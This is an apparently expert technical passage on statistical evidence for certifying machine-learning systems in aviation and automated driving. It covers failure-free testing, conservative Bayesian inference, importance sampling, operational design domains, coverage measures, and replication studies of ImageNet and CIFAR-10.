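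They also considered whether engineers could test a program, fix each fault they find, and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times, because the faults that caused frequent failures had already been removed.

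Fixing a network is hard because engineers retrain it instead of correcting one line, and retraining can change its behaviour on inputs it used to handle well. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from tests of the software version the claim covers.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for road vehicles in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. Showing that it was 20% better would take about five billion miles, allowing for the deaths that would occur during the test.

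Nobody seriously disputes this arithmetic. The replies to it all rely on information from outside the test results, and their value depends on how well the developer can justify that information.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. "95% confidence" then means a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit, whereas in the zero-failure rule it means that a system above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. But a full prior requires a probability for every possible rate, and nobody can justify them all. These probabilities heavily affect the conclusion when a test finds few or no failures.

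Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states only a goal g and the probability θ that the system meets it, plus a floor below which no real system's failure rate could lie. Many priors fit these statements. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. After n failure-free trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

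θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The formula pessimistically assumes that a system that meets its goal has a rate of exactly g and no lower, and that a system that misses its goal has a rate just above p, where the miss is hardest to detect.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's question, with the goal that the car be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the car met that goal would need 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million. One who was only 10% sure would need 476 million. For the runway detector, an assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the failure rate was at most 0.1% would need 53 approaches instead of about 200 to test the 1.5% limit.

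In both cases, the assessor had most of the final 95% confidence before the test. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence in the goal needs no test, so the regulator has to examine where θ comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify conventionally, and on how often similar systems have met their goals. This approach is reasonable for a car with an independent emergency brake. For the runway network, the developer would need a record of comparable networks in service, and few exist. The method also cannot support any limit below g, however long the test lasts, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

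Failures greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues consider a record with 43 deaths, consistent with a car 20% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's approach needs about five billion miles to establish that level of safety, and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs 79 billion.

Assessors can also carry evidence over from an earlier version, but even a little doubt about whether it still applies can mean much more testing. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. The new version needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city, and it would apply each time a developer retrained the runway detector.

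A regulator may care more about whether the next hundred flights are free of failures than about the failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that is consistent with an assessor's partial beliefs. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and the detector then completes 200 approaches without failure, the probability that the next 100 are also failure-free is at least 89%. The worst case here is a detector with a failure rate of about 0.5%, which is low enough that it could pass the test but high enough that it could fail soon afterwards. For the claim about the 1.5% limit, the worst case was a rate just above 1.5%. A prior that is cautious for one claim can therefore be too optimistic for another,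 so developers have to repeat the analysis whenever they change the claim.

The most recent application, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), concerns a classifier in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The classifier can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. The calculation shows that counting both errors simply as failures can be more optimistic than distinguishing them, even though it seems cautious. If an assessor has no evidence that a good classifier ever intervenes needlessly, a single needless intervention suggests that the classifier is bad. In the worst case, the assessor's confidence drops to zero and no amount of further testing restores it.

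If the assessor can justify a tiny minimum rate for each type of error, confidence can recover, but slowly. In an example where one failure follows about 900 billion correct decisions, the classifier needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to restore that confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as when the assessor ignores the type of failure. The example uses illustrative targets and no real fleet data, so it tests the method rather than any car. It still gives the runway developer another reason to count missed and false runways separately.

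The same analysis considers an assessor who doubts that the trials are independent. As failure-free results accumulate, the assessor's confidence first rises and then falls towards zero, because an unreliable classifier would also produce a very long perfect record if it had met only easy conditions. Two hundred flawless approaches in one calm summer could be explained the same way. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that, under such doubts, a record with some failures can eventually support near-certainty that the failure rate is low enough. A plausible reason is that isolated failures show that the tests included hard conditions and that the system recovered from them.

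### Importance sampling and accelerated testing

If failures are rare because difficult conditions are rare, developers can test those conditions more often and correct for it afterwards. In importance sampling, they draw test cases from a distribution Q that favours difficult conditions and weight each failure by how common its conditions are in D relative to Q:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ [D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

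Suppose rain at dusk occurs on one approach in 1,000. A test of 30,000 ordinary approaches would include about 30 of these. The developer could instead simulate 1,000 approaches in rain at dusk. If the detector failed on 20, rain at dusk would contribute 2% of 0.1%, or two failures per 100,000 approaches. But if rain at dusk occurred on one approach in 200, it would contribute ten per 100,000, which would use up the whole allowance of one in 10,000. The method requires far fewer flights, but it assumes that the developer knows how often each condition occurs and that Q covers all the conditions in which the detector fails. A test that never samples glare, for example, would miss any failures caused by it.

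Durand and colleagues used a version of this method on their runway detector. Their algorithm fits a simple model of where the detector fails, uses it to choose the next simulated images, and estimates the overall failure probability by importance sampling. To keep the example easy to plot, they varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of descent. After 33 iterations they stopped, with an estimate of 5.8 failures per 1,000, which is 58 times the allowance. One remedy they propose is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

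That result is useful even if the simulator is imperfect, because it shows the engineers where to look. A passing result would need more support, since it would depend on the assumed distributions of distance and angle, on how realistic the images are, and on there being no important failures related to anything else, such as weather. Durand and colleagues recommend flying some of the selected test points to check the simulator. These flights can confirm a boundary between success and failure that the algorithm found, but they cannot confirm that there are no others.

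Accelerated testing runs the system faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that it would be practical only for systems that receive inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could meet their target after 16 days of testing, but one that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years. Faster computing has weakened this objection. Three billion hours at ten frames a second is about 10^14 frames, and 10,000 processors that each handled 1,000 frames a second would finish in about four months. The developer would still need 10^14 realistic, correctly labelled frames, which would have to come from a simulator. That simulator would need to reproduce once-in-a-billion-hours events at the right frequency, and no one has data from enough real flights to check that it does.

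### Extrapolating from near misses

The zero-failure rule treats a perfect approach and a very narrow escape as equal successes. Extreme-value methods use the difference between them. The developer measures how badly things went on each approach, for example by the largest error in the estimated runway position, and fits a curve to the worst results. A standard formula for the chance that the error exceeds a large value z is

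P(error > z) ≈ P(error > u) × (1 + ξ(z − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where u is a high threshold that some test results exceed, σ describes how far beyond it they typically go, and ξ describes how slowly the tail of the curve dies away.

Suppose the largest error exceeds 10 metres on 20 of the 200 test approaches, σ is 2 metres, and an error of 30 metres would be dangerous. If ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−(z − u)/σ) and the formula gives about 4.5 dangerous errors per million approaches. If ξ is 0.2, it gives about 410 per million, 90 times as many and well above the allowance. With only 20 large errors to fit, the statistical uncertainty in ξ is also about 0.2, so we cannot tell from the test which value is right.

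More data would narrow that range, but the extrapolation would still assume that dangerous errors are larger versions of the moderate ones. This is often true of floods or metal fatigue, where damage grows with load. Littlewood and Strigini warn against such continuity assumptions for software, because its failures tend to come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of one stress. Networks can behave similarly, since a small change in the input sometimes causes a large change in the output. A detector might place the runway within a metre on every test approach and then, in unfamiliar light, report a taxiway instead, which nobody could have predicted from its earlier position errors.

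## Whether the data cover the operating domain

Every confidence limit calculated so far assumes that the test approaches resemble those on which pilots will use the detector. Nobody can check this from the test result, so the developer needs a detailed operational design domain (ODD) and a way to compare the recordings with it.

### Writing an ODD

EASA does not prescribe a format. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) proposes a table based on ISO 34503, a standard for describing the operating conditions of automated road vehicles. Each row gives a parameter, its range, and whether that range is included or excluded. The rows are grouped into scenery, environment (mainly weather), and dynamic elements such as other aircraft and the developer's own. For a network's ODD, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based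 Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* adds a group for influences from the rest of the system and two columns, one for the parameter's distribution and one for the sensor that measures it. A short ODD for the runway detector, without the sensor column, could look like this.

| Group | Qualifier | Parameter | Range | Distribution in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Include | Runway surface | Asphalt, concrete | Shares from airport registers |
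| Scenery | Exclude | Runway surface | Grass, gravel | – |
| Environment | Include | Light | Day, dusk, night | Shares from flight schedules |
| Environment | Include | Precipitation | None, rain | Shares from weather records |
| Environment | Include | Visibility | 6 km or more | Weather records; lower in rain |
| Environment | Exclude | Snow on the runway | Any visible amount | – |
| Dynamic elements | Include | Distance to the runway | 0.3–3 nautical miles | Even along the approach |
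| Dynamic elements | Include | Bank angle | −10° to +10° | Centred on 0°, wider in crosswind |
| Rest of the system | Include | Lens | Dry, wet | Wet only during or just after rain |

In Werner's scheme, a table that includes two ranges also includes every combination of their values. Nobody may operate the system in a condition that the table excludes. Parameters missing from the table are assumed to have no effect, and the developer has to validate that assumption later.

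Because of the rule on combinations, the developer must also write down how the parameters depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy, and the relations between them the ontology. A system-level table for collision avoidance in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* includes airspeeds from 0 to 600 knots and altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. Taken literally, the table covers an aeroplane at zero airspeed at 66,000 feet, so a tester would look for data that cannot exist. The table also excludes "any" adverse weather, so an engineer sorting recordings may not know whether light drizzle counts. A numerical limit, such as 6 kilometres of visibility, is easier to apply.

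Some parameters need to be expressed in terms of the camera image. A 45-metre-wide runway seen from three nautical miles looks as wide as a 30-metre-wide runway seen from two. If the detector's performance depends on how many pixels the runway fills, the developer should record the pixel count as well as the distance.

To turn the ODD into a data requirement, the developer must decide how much evidence each part needs. Two surfaces, three kinds of light and two kinds of precipitation make 12 combinations. If the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the detector fails on fewer than 10% of approaches in each combination, the rule for failure-free tests requires 29 approaches per combination, or 348 in total. The developer has recorded only 200, most of them for training. Someone must also log the weather on every flight, because camera frames don't include a measurement of rain.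 The developer also needs some recordings of excluded conditions, such as snow-covered runways, to test whether a run-time monitor detects that the aircraft has left the ODD.

### Completeness against representativeness

A test set built this way would be fairly complete, because it would contain all 12 combinations, but not representative, because it would contain them in equal numbers when some are much rarer than others in service. If a combination occurs on 1% of flights, the developer would have to record about 2,900 ordinary flights to get 29 examples by chance. The practical alternative is to over-sample the rare combination, which gives up the natural proportions. The MLEAP Consortium considers this trade-off necessary because a network cannot model rare cases correctly unless developers amplify them. It wants the ODD to set the intended balance and developers to justify it.

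Over-sampling changes the average error. Suppose for simplicity that all approaches take place by day, at dusk or on rainy nights.

| Condition | Error | Share in test set 1 | Contribution | Share in test set 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45 points | 70% | 0.35 points |
| Dusk | 1% | 8% | 0.08 points | 10% | 0.10 points |
| Rain at night | 20% | 2% | 0.40 points | 20% | 4.00 points |
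| Average error | | | **0.93%** | | **4.45%** |

The same model's average error is almost five times as high on the second test set. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a similar example with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

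Both testers could have found the right figure by multiplying each condition's result by its share in service and adding up the products. This reweighting works like importance sampling. If the runway developer reports the three error rates separately, an operator with a wetter climate can recalculate the average using its own shares. The operator can also see the 20% error rate, which matters more than either average to a crew landing in rain at night.

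For test data, reweighting removes much of the conflict between completeness and representativeness. Moderate over-sampling of rare conditions can even make the average more precise. With 1,000 independent test cases in the natural proportions of 90, 8 and 2%, the standard error of the average (its typical random error) is about 0.29 percentage points. Only 20 cases come from rainy nights, and four errors among them would be compatible with a true error rate from about 6% to 44%. With 800 daytime cases and 100 in each of the other two conditions, the standard error of the reweighted average is about 0.25 points, and the same 20% observed error rate on rainy nights would be compatible with a true rate of about 13–29%.

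Like importance sampling, reweighting fails if the developer gets the shares wrong or omits an important condition. Each condition must also be uniform enough for a single error rate to describe it. Suppose that at night the detector is wrong on 5% of frames in drizzle and 35% in heavy rain. A test with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 20%, but an operator with heavy rain in 80% of its wet-night frames will see 29%. Wiesbrock uses a "uniformity hypothesis" to decide when developers can stop subdividing conditions.

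Correcting the proportions in the training data is less certain to help. The MLEAP Consortium tried two ways of handling unbalanced data for its drone collision-avoidance network, and neither clearly improved generalisation.

### Comparing the data with the intended shares

Estimates of how often each operating condition occurs in service have to come from a source other than the test set. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose that developers use real operational data if they exist, and representative simulations if not. If neither is available, developers make a physically reasonable assumption, such as a normal distribution, or, failing that, use expert knowledge or standards. If they have none of these, they flag the parameter as undefined.

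It is much easier to find how often a single condition occurs than how often several occur together. If half of all approaches take place at night and 20% in rain, approaches in rain at night could still make up anything from 0% to 20% of the total. Developers cannot realistically list a probability for every combination in a large ODD, so Wiesbrock asks them only for the distribution of each parameter and for formulas that describe known dependencies, such as higher temperatures in summer. Algorithms then fill in the rest of the joint distribution. The filled-in part is still an assumption, and developers should check it against real flights for the combinations that cause most errors.

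EASA expects applicants to compare the data with the intended distribution using goodness-of-fit tests, such as the chi-squared test. Stefani and colleagues found that test unsuitable for large data sets. For example, suppose three categories should make up 90, 8 and 2% of the data but actually make up 89, 8.5 and 2.5%. With 1,000 independent records, the test does not reject the match at the usual 5% significance level. With 100,000 records in the same proportions, it rejects the match overwhelmingly, because the test statistic grows with the number of records as well as the size of the difference.

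Stefani and colleagues prefer measures of size alone. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds:

D = Σ P(c) ln(P(c)/Q(c)),

where P(c) is the intended share of condition c and Q(c) is its share in the data. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as strong evidence of representativeness, although they describe their thresholds as guidance rather than regulatory limits. This threshold is too lenient for rare, dangerous conditions. If rainy nights made up 0.2% of the test set instead of 2%, with correspondingly more daytime data, D would be only 0.028. The detector's measured average error would be 0.58% instead of 0.93%.

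Their comparison also covers only one parameter at a time. If a data set contains rain only by day, its shares of rain and of night can both be correct even though it has no rain at night. Catching such gaps requires a separate completeness check on pairs of parameters.

### Combinatorial coverage

Twelve parameters with five values each have 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations, which is too many to test. EASA's pairwise rule requires far fewer tests. The twelve parameters form 66 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,650 value pairs. Each test covers 66 of these, so the developer needs at least 25 tests. The true minimum is somewhat higher, because 25 tests can cover every value pair only when there are at most six parameters with five values each. Covering every combination of values for every set of three parameters takes at least 125 tests.

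Combinatorial coverage is the share of required combinations that the data contain. A data set with 1,485 of the 1,650 value pairs has 90% pairwise coverage, and the developer can use the list of missing pairs to decide what to record next. The developer should first remove impossible pairs, such as a wet lens during a long dry spell, which is another reason to write down dependencies.

Testing only pairs of parameter values assumes that no failure requires a particular combination of three or more. Testers of conventional software often accept this assumption because many known faults depend on only one or two parameters. A neural network combines all its inputs in every calculation, so the assumption needs separate evidence there. If each parameter has five values, any three parameters have 125 combinations. A set of 25 tests can cover at most a fifth of them, so it would probably miss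 a failure that occurs in only one.

A pair also counts as covered after a single test. That is reasonable for a software fault that appears whenever its conditions are met, but a detector that fails in 20% of cases in rain at night would pass a single test there four times out of five. The developer would need 14 independent cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial testing ignores how often conditions occur, so its results are not valid for a statistical system. The objection is correct for error rates. In a pairwise test set, each value of a parameter appears about equally often, so the average error over the set does not estimate the error in service. Developers can still use such a set to find combinations that need more testing.

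### MLEAP's trials of assessment methods

These calculations assume that every recording comes with a value for each parameter. The MLEAP Consortium looked for methods that assess completeness and representativeness more directly, including methods that use the images or sounds themselves. It reviewed more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that influence the two properties, from the network's architecture to how people label the data. It then tried selected methods on small data sets, on larger ones, and finally on its aviation tasks.

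The methods gave useful results for tables and images. For speech, the consortium analysed embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a recording) and got no helpful results. The consortium found the trials encouraging and dismissed few methods, but no tested method isolated completeness or representativeness, or even a subset of the factors that influence them. Experts still had to interpret every result, and no method was sufficient by itself.

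One reason is that researchers designed most of the methods for other purposes. Entropy, for example, measures how evenly the data are spread over the conditions, so a set with equal numbers of day, dusk and rainy-night frames gets the maximum score. If those conditions make up 90, 8 and 2% of real operation, a representative set gets about a third of that score. A low score could therefore mean either a poor data set or an accurate one. Principal component analysis reduces many measurements to a few dimensions for plotting, but one survey that MLEAP cites warns that analysts interpret the plots mostly by eye and may see the patterns they expect.

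The consortium also names a more basic obstacle, which is that measuring completeness or representativeness objectively requires knowing the full extent and distribution of what the data are supposed to represent. This is possible for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, whose lookup tables define every input, but nobody has such a table for the appearance of runways. MLEAP therefore recommends specifying the data from the ODD, then using the trained model's behaviour to find and correct biases in the data. For example, if the runway detector had an unexpectedly high error at one airport, that would be a reason to look for a condition that the data cover badly.

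### Deriving an ODD from data

Experts may be unable to write down all the ranges and dependencies of a complex system. Christensen and colleagues propose calculating them from recorded operations instead. Their method treats each record as a point whose coordinates are its parameter values, such as speed and relative altitude. Around each point xᵢ it places a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions are wide where records lie close together and narrow around isolated ones. The method then combines them into an overall affinity:

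α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)).

If two records each give a new condition an affinity of 0.5, the combined affinity is 0.75. A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold, which developers set using held-out records. For example, they might accept a threshold that wrongly excludes 10% of future conditions like those records. If some records are known to lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby functions until those records have low affinity.

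A simpler method draws the smallest convex shape around all the records, but this also encloses any gaps between them. Christensen and colleagues compared their method with this one on artificial ODDs with known boundaries, using intersection over union, a measure of overlap. On a banana-shaped region, their method scored 0.775 and the convex shape scored 0.338. On a ring, the scores were almost equal, at 0.892 and 0.898, although the convex shape filled in the hole.

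They also tested the method on two simplified collision-avoidance systems, a vertical one that advises pilots to climb or descend and a horizontal one that advises them to turn. The recordings supplied about 622,000 points for the vertical system and 386,000 for the horizontal one. The test used another million points for each, some outside the known ODD. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But with the threshold set for 10% wrongful exclusions, it recognised only 59% of the points inside the ODD for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the 10% applies to conditions like those in the recordings, and the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the ODD.

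These results support using the method to find gaps in data, but not using it alone to define the ODD. If the runway developer derived the ODD from the recordings, those same recordings would almost automatically cover it. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their region shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It excludes valid conditions that are missing from the recordings and includes any unsafe ones that were recorded. The results can also depend strongly on the settings when data are sparse. In an artificial example with only five parameters, the overlap at a fixed threshold was at most 0.03 with the standard setting for the width of the functions, but up to 0.59 with another. A developer can learn more by comparing the calculated region with an ODD that experts wrote independently, because any difference points to something missing from either the recordings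 or the experts' ODD.

### Parameters that nobody listed

Neither the kernel method nor combinatorial coverage can find a parameter that nobody recorded. A data set can cover every pair in the table and still contain no glare from a wet runway. A run-time monitor that checks only the listed parameters would not detect the glare either.

Developers can make such omissions less likely by searching systematically. Werner divides the environment into layers, such as permanent objects, temporary changes and weather, and lists what could matter in each. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* recommends following the signal from its source to the sensor and noting everything that affects it on the way. For the runway detector, an engineer would follow the light from the runway surface through the air and the lens to the image, and would have a good chance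 of thinking of standing water, heat haze and insects on the lens. Developers can also find further parameters by consulting standards, outside experts and data sets from similar systems.

Developers can also test whether the list is adequate. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures of coverage that de Gelder and colleagues introduced for automated vehicles. The first measures how much of the ODD the recorded driving scenarios cover. The second measures how much of the driving data the developer's catalogue of scenarios covers, which can reveal events that the catalogue omits. To apply the second measure to runways, reviewers could watch a random sample of ordinary approaches and note anything visible that has no row in the ODD, such as smoke or construction vehicles. They should pay particular attention to approaches where the detector failed. If a third of the failures involved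 a wet runway, but only 5% of all approaches did, surface water should become a parameter.

The possibility of unlisted parameters is also the best reason to keep a random sample of real flights in the test set, even if the developer over-samples rare conditions elsewhere. Unlisted conditions appear in a random sample about as often as they do in service, and the errors they cause count towards the average even if nobody knows the reason. How well this works depends on the sample size. A sample of 200 independent approaches has an 87% chance of including glare at least once if glare affects one approach in 100, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in 1,000.

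## What happens when models meet new data

The most direct way to check a held-out test result is to run the same model, unchanged, on newly collected data. Researchers have done this with photographs, hospital records and flights, and the models usually did worse than on the original test. Regulators need to know why, because a test set that has been reused too often needs replacing, whereas a model that fails in new conditions needs more training data or a narrower approval.

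### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing networks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years, and many suspected that the networks had become fitted to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original procedures to build new test sets. They took pictures from the same sources, used ImageNet candidates uploaded in a similar period, and followed the original labelling instructions. They then ran a decade's worth of networks on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

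Every network did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, older method without a deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% | 14.4% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 17.1% | 27.8% |
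| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.5% | 56.0% |

The best CIFAR-10 network lost only 2.9 points of accuracy on new data, but its error rate almost tripled. Because a safety assessment relies on the error rate, a drop in accuracy that looks small on a leaderboard could still invalidate the assessment.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points, so ten extra points on the old images went with about eleven on the new ones. This is evidence against overfitting to the test set. Recht and colleagues split the change into three parts, which in terms of error are

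E_new − E_old = (E_out − E_old) + (E′_out − E_out) + (E_new − E′_out).

E_old and E_new are the error rates on the two test sets, and E_out and E′_out are the out-of-sample errors for the distributions they were drawn from. The first bracket is how much reusing the old test set has lowered the error measured on it. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two distributions, and the third is random variation from sampling the new test set.

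With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one point at 95% confidence. If reuse were the main cause, it should have affected the later networks most, because their designers had the most old results to learn from. Those networks would have gained much less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained slightly more. The difference in difficulty is therefore the most likely cause, though the experiment cannot rule out that reuse inflated every network's score by the same amount.

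### How a careful copy can be harder than the original

For both versions of ImageNet, paid workers looked at grids of photographs and clicked on those that showed a given object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who chose it. Recht and colleagues used selection frequency to draw three test sets from one pool of candidates.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
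|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website. The choice of rule alone changed the average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst networks developed after AlexNet.

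The main results come from the first rule, which was meant to make the new images as easy as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it probably did not, because only about ten workers had judged each image. Suppose that nine workers in ten would select an easy image and six in ten a hard one, and that 80% of the original test images are easy but only 20% of the new candidates are. Among images that exactly nine of ten workers selected, about 2.5% of the originals would be hard, compared with 29% of the candidates, so the new set would be harder even though the observed frequencies match.

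Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias, they attributed 8.1 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy to the harder selection and left 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, unexplained. The estimate depends on a statistical model of the true frequencies, and a simpler correction left 4.6 points unexplained.

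The runway developer could make the same mistake when ordering a second test set. If an observer judges visibility by eye and the new flights took place in a hazier season, the new frames will still be hazier on average than old frames with the same rating. Instrument readings from the airports would reduce the problem. But even if the drop in performance is fully explained, it is relevant to certification if the harder images lie inside the ODD, because the detector will have to process such images in service.

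### Reuse in competitions and in language-model tests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) more directly tested the effect of reusing test data, by studying more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors submit predictions and see their score on the public part of the test data as often as the rules allow. The organisers use the private part only once, for the final ranking. Most competitions split the test data randomly, so a large difference between the public and private scores would point to overfitting.

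"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" found little evidence of substantial overfitting in Kaggle competitions. The larger differences between public and private test scores came mostly from competitions where the public test set was small or the split was not random. Reusing the test set did far less harm than worst-case calculations for adaptive testing allow. Recht and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Researchers may adopt a new model only when it clearly beats the old one, which limits what they learn from the test set, and networks trained in similar ways may be too alike for the choice among them to matter much. An aircraft developer could overfit to 40 held-out landing approaches much more easily than researchers could overfit to the 50,000 images in ImageNet's original validation set.

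Language models are more exposed because their training text can contain the test itself. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) checked for this with over a thousand new problems written to match GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic questions. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Verified did find leakage in leading models. The reassuring results from Kaggle therefore apply only where the test answers have stayed secret.

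### Models with equal scores and different behaviour

A held-out test can be uncontaminated and still not show how the model will behave on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but rely on different features of the input.

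In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard ImageNet network that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about a tenth of a percentage point on the ordinary test images, but more than ten times as large on some artificially degraded images, such as pixelated ones. The researchers found a similar pattern in networks that diagnose eye disease from retinal photographs, when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

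The runway developer might train Model A twice and get a held-out error of 2% both times. Suppose one copy relies on the edges of the runway and the other on the painted markings. On frames with worn markings, the first is wrong 3% of the time and the second 15%. If these frames make up 1% of the test set, this gap adds only 0.12 percentage points to the difference in overall error, too little for most tests to detect. At an airport with worn markings, the second copy would be wrong five times as often as the first.

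Stress tests on worn markings would reveal the difference between the two copies, but only if somebody had thought to test that condition. The experiment also shows that the developer should run those tests on the exact network intended for the aircraft, because a good result for an earlier copy does not show that a retrained one will do well, even if the data, code and held-out score are the same.

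### Predicting performance from older results

The stable rankings on the rebuilt test sets suggest that a developer might be able to predict accuracy in new conditions. The relation is clearest after converting each accuracy α to Φ⁻¹(α), the point on a standard normal curve with a share α of the area to its left. The new and old results then lie close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(α_new) = u · Φ⁻¹(α_old) + v.

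Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a line. Each network has a skill s, and image difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a network classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), its accuracy over the test set is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). If the new test set has a different μ or σ, the networks' accuracies on the two sets still fall on a straight line after Φ⁻¹ is applied to them. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

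The CIFAR-10 figures fit this explanation well. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the older method's from 85.6% to 73.1%. On the converted scale, both fell by about 0.45. The best model lost fewer percentage points because it had a larger margin on most images, although the difficulty increased equally for both.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same kind of line in many other comparisons, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera positions. They called this "accuracy on the line". The pattern was weak or absent in some cases, such as certain kinds of image noise and tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real data sets on which models with better ordinary test scores did worse under new conditions.

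*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious about the many positive results. Networks often use shortcuts, such as a familiar road beside a runway, and a change of conditions hurts them badly only if it breaks the shortcut. Most of the popular data sets that the paper examines do not appear to contain such a change, so a good fit on them is weak evidence that the line will hold when a shortcut fails.

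The line also has limited use in certification. To draw it, the developer needs labelled data from the new conditions and results from several networks. A developer who has that labelled data could test the network directly.

O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, tried to predict a single network's performance in new conditions without labelled data from them. They measured how often a pedestrian detector missed people in each of several contexts, then weighted the results by how common each context would be in the new setting. The prediction is right only if the detector performs as well in each context in the new setting as it did in the original one.

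An algorithm defined the contexts by selecting the features that gave the most information about misses: the brightness of the image, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and the type of street. With ten levels of brightness and three types of street, these features made 60 contexts. For any context without test data, O'Brien and colleagues assumed that the detector would miss every pedestrian.

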